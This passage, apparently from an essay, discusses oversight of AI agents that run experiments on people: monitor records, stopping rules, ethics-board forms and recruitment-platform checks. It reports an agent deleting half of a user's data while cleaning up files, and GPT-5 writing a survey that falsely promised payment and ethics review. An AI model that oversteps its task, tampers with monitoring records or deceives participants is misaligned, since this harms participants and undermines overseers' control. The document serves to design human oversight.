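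The agent also should not be able to alter the records that a monitor relies on. In *The train has left the station*, Messing describes asking an agent to clean up some code and data files, after which half of the data had disappeared, though they were recoverable. Coding agents often ask permission before acting, but users can turn these requests off, so a safeguard that depends on them may not last.

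In *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* (2026), Hosseini, Murad and Resnik warn of "responsibility gaps", which The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Scientific Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* explains as cases where no human is clearly responsible when errors cause harm. They suggest that research teams consider appointing a person as "AI guarantor" to oversee and take responsibility for the integrity of the AI's contributions. In an experiment on people, the guarantor would also need live access to participants' complaints and the power to halt recruitment.

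A second AI could help by reading thousands of messages and passing on the worrying ones. Letting it decide what to do about them is harder to justify. Advarra's *New Paper Makes the Case for AI-Specific Guidance in Research Oversight* summarizes an argument that oversight depends on value judgments that people cannot delegate to algorithms. Advarra sells ethics reviews, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

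The psychology systems had stopping points, but none was triggered by harm. The Princeton system stopped after five rounds and each Auto-Psych run after three experiments, while Wehr and colleagues' system could decide whether another experiment was worthwhile. This is defensible in minimal-risk studies, because participants can close the page.

The software could stop recruiting when too many participants quit. In the study by Wehr and colleagues, 11 of 288 people, or about 4 percent, did not finish or left no data. If the software stopped whenever at least five of the first 25 participants quit, it would halt a harmless experiment with that dropout rate about three times in 1,000. It would halt an experiment that drove away a quarter of its participants almost 80 percent of the time. People who finish a deceptive survey without noticing the deception would not trigger the rule, so it could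 only supplement a human monitor.

If the software fails in a trial, doctors can assign treatments by coin toss, and each patient still gets a treatment that informed doctors accept. An AI-run experiment has no such fallback, because the treatment itself may be faulty. The Princeton system shows how easily designers can choose a bad fallback. Before recruiting, it simulates both theories and accepts a design only if 25 participants should be enough to tell them apart. If every design fails, it runs the last one anyway, so 25 people would spend several minutes on an experiment that had failed the system's own check. It would be safer to recruit nobody until a person has looked at the problem.

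### What ethics boards ask

US research-ethics bodies initially had a narrower view of AI. *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), by SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, describes AI and machine learning as "methods to draw inferences from data". If that is all a system does, the main ethical questions are about whose data it uses. A system that recruits people and changes what they see raises the older question of what a researcher may do to participants.

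Guidance has since widened. The federal Office for Human Research Protections held a workshop on AI, documented in *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024), and MRCT Center (2025) published a framework for boards that review clinical research involving AI. NC State University's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Generative AI (GAI)* covers research in which AI interacts with participants or manipulates their environment, which would include much of what an AI experimenter does. According to *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools*, some boards have policies on AI, some are writing them, and others have not considered the matter.

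The University of Michigan added questions about AI to its ethics application form in May 2026. The form's list of AI types includes "Agentic AI", meaning systems that take several steps using outside tools, and "Adaptive decision systems", which adjust to feedback. An agent that runs a series of experiments fits both categories, so an ethics board that sees both on one form has good reason to ask who can stop the series.

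A review form affects only researchers who apply for review. WHO notes that private companies might not submit AI-related health research for review, and that some AI developers might not realize their work counts as research on people. It suggests that the definition of research may need to expand to include work such as developing a commercial product. As with the Common Rule's limited coverage of company tests, a wider definition would help only if developers were also required to apply for review.

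Recruitment platforms could check some of the other studies. WHO's analysis of the role of outside bodies doesn't cover these platforms, yet all three psychology systems depended on Prolific for their participants. Before listing a study, a platform could require the name of a responsible person, payment in advance and an approval number that it can check with the ethics committee. GPT-5's survey, which falsely promised payment and ethics review, would have failed the payment and approval checks.
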